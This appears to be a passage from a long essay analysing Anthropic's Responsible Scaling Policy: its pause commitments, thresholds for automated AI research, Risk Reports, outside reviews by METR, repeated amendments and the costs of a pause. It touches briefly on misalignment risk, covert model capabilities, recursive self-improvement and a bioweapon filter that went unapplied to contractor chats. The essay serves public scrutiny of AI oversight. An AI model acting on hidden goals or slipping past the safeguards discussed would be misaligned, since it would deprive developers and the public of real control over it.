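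The last of these duties is weaker than the one it replaced. In version 2.2 Anthropic promised to invest significantly in making the case to the US government, but now it promises only to report the steps it took. Soon after the rewrite, GovAI thought Anthropic was doing less than its own reasoning called for. Amodei has since published an outline for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

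If the marginal argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, not just the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. This gives the trustees more power than they have over changes to the policy itself, on which the board only consults them. The trustees have no shares that would lose value if they refused.

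One weakness of the safeguard is that it depends on someone's judgment of whether the argument's role is major or only partial. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes that judgment, and is also one of the two people whose approval would otherwise be enough. Another weakness is that the extra approval applies to the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, so a model released between reports might already be in use when the board and the trust vote.

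The executives can also avoid the vote by arguing that the risk is low in absolute terms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does this in its chapter on misalignment, the danger that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. It claims, for example, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Claims like these may be correct, and they are better grounds for going ahead than a competitor's carelessness. But GovAI warned that an escape clause in the old policy would have given Anthropic a reason to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't. Under the new procedure, the temptation is instead to call the absolute risk low, which is easier because it needs two signatures and no vote.

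### One case under three versions

Suppose that in January, midway through a training run, tests show an Anthropic model has reached a threshold that requires stronger security. The security will be ready in May. A rival with weak protections will reach the same threshold in March. The two companies otherwise move at the same speed.

Under version 1.0, Anthropic pauses training in January and investigates. The alarm might be false because of the safety buffer, in which case Anthropic writes better tests, amends the policy and carries on. If the model is close to the dangerous level, training stays paused until the security is in place and Anthropic has defined the next safety level. If the model has already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic immediately locks down access to the weights, and senior staff including the chief executive consider deleting them. The rival's arrival in March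 does not change this, because an ordinary competitor does not qualify as an emergency. Anthropic resumes in May at the earliest, by which time it has gone from two months ahead of the rival to two months behind.

The pause also begins in January under version 2.2, since Anthropic may not keep training a model that needs ASL-3 security without that security in place. But a careless rival two months away is arguably "on track to imminently pass" the threshold, so Anthropic could invoke the footnote immediately. It could propose lower safeguards, get the board's approval after consulting the trust, publish the new text and resume training in February, while acknowledging the overall risk and lobbying for regulation. If the rival had equivalent safeguards, the footnote would not apply and Anthropic would wait until May.

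Under version 3.4, a weapons threshold would not require a halt to training, so this example uses the threshold for automated AI research. The late upgrade is then the protection that Anthropic recommends to the industry against the strongest attackers. A rival is only two months behind, so Anthropic would struggle to claim clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model. That rival's protections are weak, so Anthropic also can't say that all its competitors have contained the risk. Anthropic therefore has no duty to delay and can train until May without pausing, though it would need the votes of the board and the trust if the rival's conduct played a major role in the decision.

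The answer changes if the rival is slower or more careful. If it were ten months behind, and no one else were closer, Anthropic would have to delay until it had a strong safety argument, and a four-month wait would still leave it six months ahead. If the rival were two months behind, but it and any other competitors were demonstrably careful, Anthropic would have to wait until its own protections matched theirs. That might happen before May if their standard were lower than the one Anthropic was working towards.

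## Who decides whether safeguards are good enough

The cases so far assumed that a model had crossed a threshold and that its safeguards were late. In practice, people at Anthropic decide both points, and a favourable answer on either removes the duty to stop. If the company judges that the model gives the biology graduate no significant help, it needs no extra protections. If it judges that the help is significant but that its classifiers will block it, it can launch. Either way, the company has followed the policy, even if the judgement later proves wrong.

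This can happen without anyone lying, because the tests are often ambiguous and the people who interpret them know that a halt would hurt Anthropic.

### Version 2.2: two reports before going ahead

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff first ran quick tests to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had examined fully. A model counted as notably more capable if effective compute had risen fourfold, or if six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. A model that met neither criterion needed no more testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it.

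In a full examination, staff had to map the most likely routes to catastrophe and run tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. They also had to show that a realistic attacker could not elicit those skills, and forecast how the results might change before the next round. They tested versions without safety training because a model that refuses to answer may still be able to.

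Anthropic put the findings in a Capability Report, where it argued that the model was far enough below the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made "the ultimate determination" on whether that argument succeeded.

If it failed, a second document, the Safeguards Report, had to argue that the stronger protections worked, and the same two people decided whether they did. For red-teaming, Anthropic expressly set no number of hours, level of access or pass mark, because a sensible mark would depend on other things, such as how fast it could respond when someone got round the safeguards. That is a fair technical point, but it left the two executives to judge, without a fixed threshold, whether the graduate was "highly unlikely" to get help.

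Before going ahead, the executives had to share their decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, though neither body had to agree. Staff and outside experts also commented, but generally only to improve later assessments. On high-stakes issues, the executives would "likely" ask for comments first.

### Version 3.4: one report, with notice afterwards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) puts both questions into the Risk Report. The company's experts draft it, and colleagues check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the internal feedback before they make their decisions, an improvement on version 2.2. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and rule on any training or release plans that depend on it.

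The board and the trust hear about an approval "promptly" afterward. They are no longer guaranteed notice before the company goes ahead, except when marginal risk plays a major role, in which case both must approve.

Between Risk Reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves individual decisions. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, during which the model could help build its successor.

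A less visible change is in how the policy handles uncertainty. Under version 2.2, doubt about whether a model had reached a threshold led to stronger safeguards. Under version 3.4, the threshold for automated AI research is met "if we determine" that it is, so safeguards stay the same while the question is unresolved.

### What counts as automated research

Version 2.2 had two thresholds for AI that does AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could cause "dramatic acceleration" in the rate at which AI systems improve. A model that reached the higher threshold needed at least ASL-4 security. Anthropic could rule out both thresholds by showing that a model was unable to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

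Version 3.4 has a single threshold that can be met in two ways. The first is for models to fully substitute for Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, which the policy defines as "within a factor of 5". If the staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did all their work for $5 billion would presumably count. Anthropic's index of research automation suggests that full substitution is some way off. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction, with human oversight. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

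The second route is a doubled rate of progress. In the policy's example, the normal rate is a ninefold gain in a year, from a tripling of computing power and a tripling of algorithmic efficiency. Gains multiply from year to year, so doubling that rate means an 81-fold gain in a year. An 18-fold gain would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace. Doubling researchers' productivity may not double the rate of progress either, because they may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

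Speed alone does not meet the test, since more staff or more computing power could also explain a doubling.

Anthropic revised this threshold twice in 2026. It described the April revision as mostly a clarification after further discussion, but conceded that some changes were substantive and said they better reflected its intent. The July revision added the comparison with the fastest pace Anthropic had sustained for at least three model generations without much help from AI, so that a steady pace alone would not count. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

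Under the July wording, the pace Anthropic must reach to cross the threshold depends on how it explains its past progress. Suppose its progress sped up by a quarter in 2025. If AI caused the speedup, the older, slower pace remains the baseline. If better methods and more staff caused it, and the speedup lasted three generations, the faster pace becomes the baseline, and Anthropic has to reach two and a half times the older pace to cross the threshold.

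The next Risk Report assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July, one week after the July revision took effect. The timing is awkward. But in November Anthropic declared that the narrower threshold had been met, which counts against the idea that it rewrote the test to avoid ever meeting it.

### The August verdict and METR's objection

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It had no plan to release an internal model called Model 2, but it was not slowing development in general.

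Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found less confidence in that rating than before because the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that the models now scored too high for the tests to tell them apart. The rating therefore depended more on trends and explanations of their causes, which are easier to dispute. Anthropic also included Claude's review of its misalignment assessment, an odd choice because the assessment covers whether Claude can be trusted.

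*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI explained the acceleration in 2025, but it also thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trends.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, read the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But it found it "plausible" that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, which METR treats as an early warning. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private report's figures and thought the public version understated it.

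In the policy's ninefold example, a pace of 1.97 gives a yearly gain of about 76-fold, while a gain of 81-fold would meet the test. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell those two gains apart. METR later used benchmark scores to estimate the pace at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In the same example, that interval corresponds to yearly gains from 27-fold to about 470-fold.

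Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July, so the August verdict was defensible. The burden of proof still mattered, because a plausible crossing would probably have been enough to require stronger safeguards under version 2.2 but required nothing under version 3.4.

In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of the February Risk Report, METR's reviewers found the evidence inadequate to establish Anthropic's conclusion, yet agreed that the risk was very low. They had seen five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Reviewers who know the field can believe a conclusion for their own reasons, even if the argument they are given doesn't establish it. Their agreement is reassuring about the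 model, but much less so about a policy that relies on Anthropic making good arguments.

### How the answer changed in November

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled comes from a much larger study, also published on 5 November. METR based the estimate on about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and roughly 15 interviews with key staff. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

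The staff surveys show why Anthropic does not use productivity as its test. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the most capable internal model reported in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double the gain they had reported with an earlier model, Mythos 5, a few months before. If they were right, a twelvefold gain in productivity went with only a doubling of progress. But they may have been wrong, since people judge poorly how long a task would have taken them without AI. METR found the answers hard to interpret.

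Different readers drew different conclusions from the same evidence. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not present herself as part of the investigation, thought the threshold "has already been crossed". Her comment appears in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The newsletter also reports that Anthropic's own estimate of the speed-up rose from at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with that model, to about 1.7 in a later card.

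On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it amended the prospectus for its share sale to say it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In an earlier amendment, it had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report that cites Gizmodo, describes the same change.

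Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows Anthropic to act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This is sensible, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. The prospectus does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

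The November finding is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders will reach an unwelcome conclusion, but I would not put much weight on it because it did not oblige them to stop anything. The duty to delay also depends on competitors, and the policy applies the label "highly capable" to particular models. Anthropic had not publicly said that any of its models was over the threshold, and said it was still "evaluating the implications". The finding also came five days after METR's studies, in a document where misleading investors is a legal risk. A harder test would be a case where the same finding required an immediate halt.

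### A safeguard that was switched off

The other judgement, that the safeguards are good enough, can be wrong simply because a safeguard is not running. Anthropic introduced classifiers to block biological weapons content in May 2025, but they did not run on chats with contractors until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it approved its February 2026 Risk Report. In August, it disclosed the gap and revised its February risk assessment upward, though still no higher than "low".

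Contractors are presumably easier to trace than anonymous customers, so the danger may have been small. But the executives had approved a description of the safeguards that was partly untrue. An outside reviewer who read only the report would also have missed the error, though one with access to the systems might have caught it.

### When outsiders have to be let in

The policy requires Anthropic to commission a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that a report meets this description. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review of any report. It had not done so by the August report, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk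 Report*.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the trust must approve the choice. Reviewers need expertise in testing for dangerous abilities and reasons to be candid. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, or family members, partners or housemates who work there. METR looks like a reasonable fit. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It does have a prior connection to Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic modelled on the responsible scaling framework that METR introduced.

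Anthropic's executives approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust. Reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to move the review ahead of the board's. For now, reviewers have no power to delay anything, though their comments can embarrass Anthropic.

In practice, the terms of METR's reviews varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the internal report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. thezvi summarized the review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low.

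For the larger November study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to far more data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still tell readers that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and show others how to go faster. The second reason is serious, but it applies only to publication and would not prevent an outsider who has seen the evidence from having a say in the decision.

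### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees. METR's autumn studies did not test this arrangement. McCandlish described the acceleration study as separate from it. Jurkovic and colleagues began their work before Anthropic set out the terms, and they did not have the access Anthropic described.

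thezvi reported that by December the AI companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them the promised full, employee-like access, because the companies had intellectual property to protect and found the arrangement expensive and annoying. METR had faced a milder restriction when Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Partial access may be enough to check a benchmark score, but it is worse for finding problems that nobody at the company has noticed, like the contractor chats, because evaluators can't know which withheld material to ask about.

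Even full access would not include the power to stop a model. Amodei wants that power to come from legislation. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei proposes mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, and that regulators could block both releases and internal training. Amodei has also written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

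### Does anyone outside know enough?

Anthropic defends the present arrangement on the grounds that nobody else is ready to take over. Its policy says there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for reviews of this kind, and calls the company's own attempts an experiment. The evidence and most of the people who understand it are inside the AI companies. METR's experience supports this. Its view of what might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it considered the two employees it worked with most closely the leading experts on the question. A regulator with less access and less time could easily block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

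But METR also shows how quickly an outsider can learn. After a few months of work, it publicly said it was plausible that the threshold had been crossed, five days before Anthropic announced its own finding. Anthropic could also reduce some of outsiders' ignorance, because it decides how much they see. Its own policy says it would probably be best for third parties to determine whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate.

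An outside body would need to know less to rule that a company had not yet proved its case than to certify a model as safe. METR in effect ruled this way on the February Risk Report, but Anthropic did not have to stop anything as a result.

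## Changing the policy instead of pausing

Anthropic can continue without breaking its policy by changing the policy first. It could do this even if everyone at the company agreed that a model had crossed a threshold, that its safeguards were not ready in time and that the policy required a halt.

### How an amendment passes

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose consent it does not need. Anthropic then publishes the new version and records the differences in a change log. Under version 2.2, it had to publish "before any changes take effect". Version 3.4 allows publication "prior to or on" the effective date, so the public may first learn of a weaker rule on the day it takes effect. Anthropic has amended the policy eight times, including five times in 2026.

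The amendment procedure includes no notice period or public consultation, and it does not prevent an amendment from applying to a model the company has already trained. The two people who propose amendments also decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate. If the policy required them to order a pause, they could therefore propose abolishing that requirement instead.

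The same procedure weakens the trust's veto over Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk, because the board could delete that veto after consulting the trust, without needing its consent. The board might hesitate, since the trust has powers over who sits on the board.

Anthropic's compliance checks would not catch any of this. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but properly changing a rule is not a breach.

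In one small case, Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It responded by extending the interval to six months in the new version of the policy, and said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often rather than well. That explanation is plausible, and the three-day delay probably did no harm.

### When a self-imposed rule holds

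A precommitment is a choice made now to restrict one's choices later. If the person bound by a rule can also rewrite it, the rule holds only while rewriting costs more than obeying. Three quantities matter, all as the company's leaders see them:

- P is the price of the pause, including lost sales, a lost lead and any harm they expect if a less careful rival moves ahead.
- S is the value they place on the danger that the pause would avoid.
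- R is the price of rewriting the rule, mainly in bad press and lost trust among staff, customers and lawmakers.

The rule causes a pause only if

0 < P − S < R

If P − S is negative, the leaders value the added safety more than what they lose by pausing, so they would pause even without a rule. If P − S is larger than R, they do better to rewrite the policy. Suppose they would lose 10 by pausing and value the added safety at 7, for a net loss of 3. They will pause if they would lose 5 by rewriting, but not if they would lose only 2.

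The length of the pause matters because the company loses P every week but loses most of R only once. If obeying the rule means a net loss of one unit a week and rewriting it means a loss of five, the rule can produce a four-week pause but not a ten-week one. Such a rule is therefore weakest when the missing safeguard takes longest to build.

R also depends on timing. A company that weakens a rule while a dangerous model is waiting to launch looks as if it is exempting itself from the rule. If it makes the same change a year earlier, critics can't point to a particular pause it avoided. Leaders who foresee an expensive pause therefore have a reason to rewrite the rule early.

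Anthropic may also have less damaging ways to avoid a pause than changing the policy. Under version 2.2, it could have used the exception for when competitors are careless, or concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. R is the damage from whichever option would hurt Anthropic least.

The inequality is crude, since nobody can measure these quantities in a common unit and the directors may disagree about them. But it is useful for interpreting the record of amendments. An amendment looks like evasion if Anthropic made it as its models neared a threshold and the likely alternative was a pause.

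### Four amendments

In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint, so reaching it no longer triggered ASL-3 protections automatically. Anthropic said it had used the old trigger while it worked to understand the threats better, and now believed that these abilities, at the levels it first had in mind, did not call for ASL-3. The company was still building its ASL-3 safeguards, so under the old policy, a model that reached the threshold soon afterwards would have forced a pause. But Anthropic mentioned no model close to reaching it, and the same revision added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The change looks more like a new view of the danger than a way to avoid a pause.

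In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Two months later, it activated ASL-3. Under the original promise, it would then have had to stop training if the ASL-4 tests were missing. The obvious alternative to dropping the promise was to write those tests. Anthropic did part of that work in the March revision, when it added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and said it expected this to require ASL-4.

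The amendment of 14 May 2025 is harder to defend, because Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard only days before activating it. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people Anthropic had to guard against, and the amendment extended that exclusion to all employees who could get access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic called this "a minor revision" and reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the danger. But a single employee who leaked the weights could give any number of people a model without safeguards.

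If its controls on such employees were not ready, the unamended policy could have required Anthropic to restrict the model and pause training of any model as capable. In explaining the change, Anthropic did not say whether the controls were ready. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic that January to work mainly on the policy, later wrote that there had been confusion about what ASL-3 security required. One interpretation was achievable but not very ambitious, and another was ambitious but, in his view, not reasonably achievable. His account makes it more plausible, but does not prove, that Anthropic adjusted the standard to fit what it could do.

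Anthropic removed the pause commitment itself on 24 February 2026. Two weeks earlier, it had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments more subjective than it would like. A model that crossed this capability threshold would not have forced a halt. The threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the company had contained the risks of misalignment. Anthropic was already publishing a similar document.

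The halt would have come at the next thresholds, which required ASL-4. Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing them within two years. He understood ASL-4 and above to mean protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to achieve that in time except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. The alternative to changing the policy was therefore clearly a pause, though not an immediate one. Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", which is when, according to the inequality, a rewrite would have the smallest downside.

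### When Anthropic obeyed

There is also evidence on the other side. In May 2025, Anthropic activated the stronger ASL-3 protections while still uncertain how high the weapons risk was. A company determined to avoid the burden could have used that uncertainty as an excuse not to.

The burden was also substantial. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the product and keep them cheap enough to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and decided who deserved an exemption. Partners that offered Claude on their own platforms had to run the same screening. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models this hard to misuse without something very much like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result justified the effort. Anthropic described the operational burden as reasonable.

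The policy also made even small backsliding more awkward later, because Anthropic had published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards. When someone proposed changing how the classifiers worked, colleagues would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

But obeying the policy here meant building protections, which costs far less than stopping. Anthropic shipped them, so the board never had to choose between a pause and an amendment. The security half of the standard had also just become easier to meet, and nobody noticed the gap in screening contractors' chats, described earlier, until the following year. The episode is good evidence that the policy could make Anthropic spend money and effort on safety, but little evidence either way on whether it could have made the company wait.

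### The dispute over the February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: its tests could not show clearly whether a model was dangerous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which RAND called the highest level of security "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, had said in an earlier conversation among the company's leaders that choosing tests and thresholds had proved surprisingly hard, and that there was a wide range in which nobody knew whether a model was safe.

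Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it at greater length. He had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023. He is also married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and one critic complained that others were ignoring how much money the couple stood to make.

His strongest argument is that if admitting a model has crossed a threshold brings ruinous consequences, the people who assess it are under pressure to find that it hasn't. He said he would not be excited to write Risk Reports under such conditions. Critics of the rewrite have to take this seriously, because a strict rule that causes people to misjudge the danger may protect the public less than a loose one applied honestly.

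He also thought a lone pause would backfire. He wrote that in the politics of early 2026, it would make Anthropic "look deluded and over-alarmist", while rivals gained in fundraising and recruitment. Others disagreed with this forecast. One reader argued that Anthropic had never taken a costly public step to win agreement about the risks, so the lack of agreement was little evidence of what such a step might achieve.

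Karnofsky did not rule out pausing alone in the future, but he had "very low confidence" that he could specify in advance when it would be right. A rigid commitment might therefore force a pause that nobody thought wise. More generally, he wanted rules that produced the most safety relative to their burden on the business, and feared that burdensome rules with modest benefits would discredit the whole effort.

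Much of the argument was about what Anthropic had originally promised. Karnofsky said that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal and that METR's original proposal had included an escape clause. He accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it could not later back out, and he held the company responsible for that impression.

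One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy did bind the company. He had been asking them whether Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. By his account, they answered that the policy, unlike that promise, was an explicit commitment and that he should hold Anthropic to it. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose remarks he had found consistent.

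These are one man's recollections of private conversations, and Karnofsky said he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what to whom. But the recollections fit what Anthropic was saying in public. In version 2.2, it still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

The same commenter argued that a promise is not a commitment if the promiser can change it at any time. He said Anthropic would pause only if its leaders thought a pause was a good idea, since otherwise they would change the policy. Someone who had defended the policy years earlier answered that its text had been clear about when the company would pause, and that a possible change to the text was a separate matter. That is a correct reading of the document, but it would have been little help to someone deciding whether to take a job at Anthropic,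 who also needed to know how long the rule would last.

Anthropic had always called the policy a living document. Critics took this to mean that Anthropic would adjust the safeguards as it learned more, and did not expect it to remove the if-then structure. Karnofsky replied that new kinds of project often change almost beyond recognition, and that he would never have agreed that only the details would change. His expectation was reasonable for an experiment, but it is harder to reconcile with the firm language Anthropic used in public.

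GovAI's reviewers reacted badly to the rewrite at first but warmed to it. They preferred dropping the commitment to pause and explaining why over keeping it and actually pausing, or keeping it and using the exception for careless competitors. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, but they worried less than others did because they had never really expected the company to pause. They also thought Anthropic could have bound itself in less demanding ways, for example by guaranteeing minimum staffing for its safety goals.

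Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, though he gave Anthropic credit for abandoning the commitment openly rather than just before a release, and did not think it should pause when pausing made no sense merely because it had promised to. But he argued that the company had broken promises "that people relied upon", that what remained were statements of intent, and that Anthropic had made future trust harder, both between AI companies and with governments.

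GovAI's comparison is persuasive as advice to a company that, in February 2026, already has a promise it doesn't intend to keep. But it leaves out what Anthropic gained from that promise over the previous two and a half years, which is central to Mowshowitz's complaint. GovAI and Mowshowitz can both be right, since publicly dropping the commitment may have been the best option left and Anthropic may still deserve blame for having let people rely on it.

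The rewrite has done Anthropic lasting damage. In October 2026, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin was still holding version 3 against the company, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei replied with a list of choices that had involved sacrifices for Anthropic, including its strict screening of biology questions. thezvi agreed that the sacrifices were substantial but thought that other considerations had forced several of them. The damage did not prevent a record share sale a month later, so Anthropic seems to have been able to withstand R.

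### A bad idea or a bad design?

Anthropic's rewrite of the policy is weak evidence against precommitment in general, because the company tried only a weak form of it. Its own board could withdraw the promise at short notice, and the promise covered safeguards that the company had not defined and probably could not build in time. When the safeguards were defined and achievable, as with ASL-3, Anthropic mostly implemented them.

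A better design would have made amendments slower and pauses shorter. Suppose the policy had required the trust's consent to any change and a 90-day wait between publishing a change and putting it into effect. Anthropic could not then have avoided a compulsory six-week pause by amending the policy, because the pause would have ended before the amendment took effect. Anthropic could still have avoided the pause by deciding that the model was below the threshold. Preventing that would require someone outside the company to make the judgement.

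Karnofsky's objection applies to this design too, since it would make a bad rule as hard to change as a good one. If a reckless rival were a few weeks behind, a long compulsory pause might do serious harm. That is a good argument for limiting how long a pause can last before the board may reconsider, but a weaker argument for having no compulsory pause at all.

Anthropic could also have drafted a replacement but kept the old commitment until a real case arose. Karnofsky considered this and leaned against it, though he didn't think it would obviously have been wrong. Waiting would at least have made the directors weigh a pause against an amendment in public, which they avoided by acting early.

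The amendment rule was probably loose on purpose. The people who wrote it were also the people it would have restrained, and they left their own board in control. Karnofsky thought companies were not planning to take the most demanding measures alone, whether or not Anthropic changed its policy. If so, Anthropic might never have approved a stricter rule, and a precommitment strong enough to hold would have to come largely from outside the company.

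Anthropic may be better able to keep modest promises. The delay of its next pretraining run was expected to last at least six weeks, and Amodei called it proactive, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. The company's leaders thought the delay was worthwhile, so they had no need to amend the policy to avoid it. If Anthropic can choose to pause for that long, it could plausibly have kept a promise to pause for about as long, though not a promise to wait until ASL-4 was ready.

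## What a pause would cost: revenue, investors and compute contracts

A promise to pause for six weeks is easier to keep than a promise to pause for years, largely because of money. Anthropic made its accounts public on 26 October 2026, when it filed the prospectus a company must publish before selling shares, and it amended the prospectus three times in November. The figures can be used to estimate roughly what pauses of different lengths would cost, though some of the largest figures have little bearing on that cost.

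### Revenue, losses and cash

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). It took in about $17.0 billion more in the third quarter. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that sales were running at about $81 billion a year by the end of October. That last figure is unaudited and annualised from a snapshot of sales.

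The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but most of it is a poor measure of whether the company could afford a pause. Of that loss, $72.4 billion came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares, and similar instruments. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it might have to hand over became more valuable, and accounting rules record that increase as a loss even though the company paid out no cash. Its operating loss, the shortfall from running the business, was $693 million, and the remaining $7.7 billion or so came from other items outside operations. In the first nine months of the year, operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, according to the stock market report *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026).

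On 30 June, Anthropic held $131.65 billion in cash and short-term investments. It went public on 19 November at $83 a share. The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut* reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to the company. The seven co-founders received the rest for shares of their own. Anthropic also arranged to sell $26 billion of non-voting shares privately to seven companies, including Google and Nvidia. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the banks' fee at $550 million. After that fee, the two sales would bring Anthropic's total to roughly $236 billion, assuming its cash had not changed much since June.

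### The compute contracts

Compute means the chips, data centres and power that train AI models and run them for customers. It is Anthropic's largest expense, at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, and the company buys most of it well in advance. The table uses amounts from the final prospectus where Bercea gives them. The other amounts and the exit terms come from the October filing, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

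| Supplier | Amount | Term | Does Anthropic owe it even if it trains nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased chips) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Yes, except on default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Yes, a minimum regardless of use |
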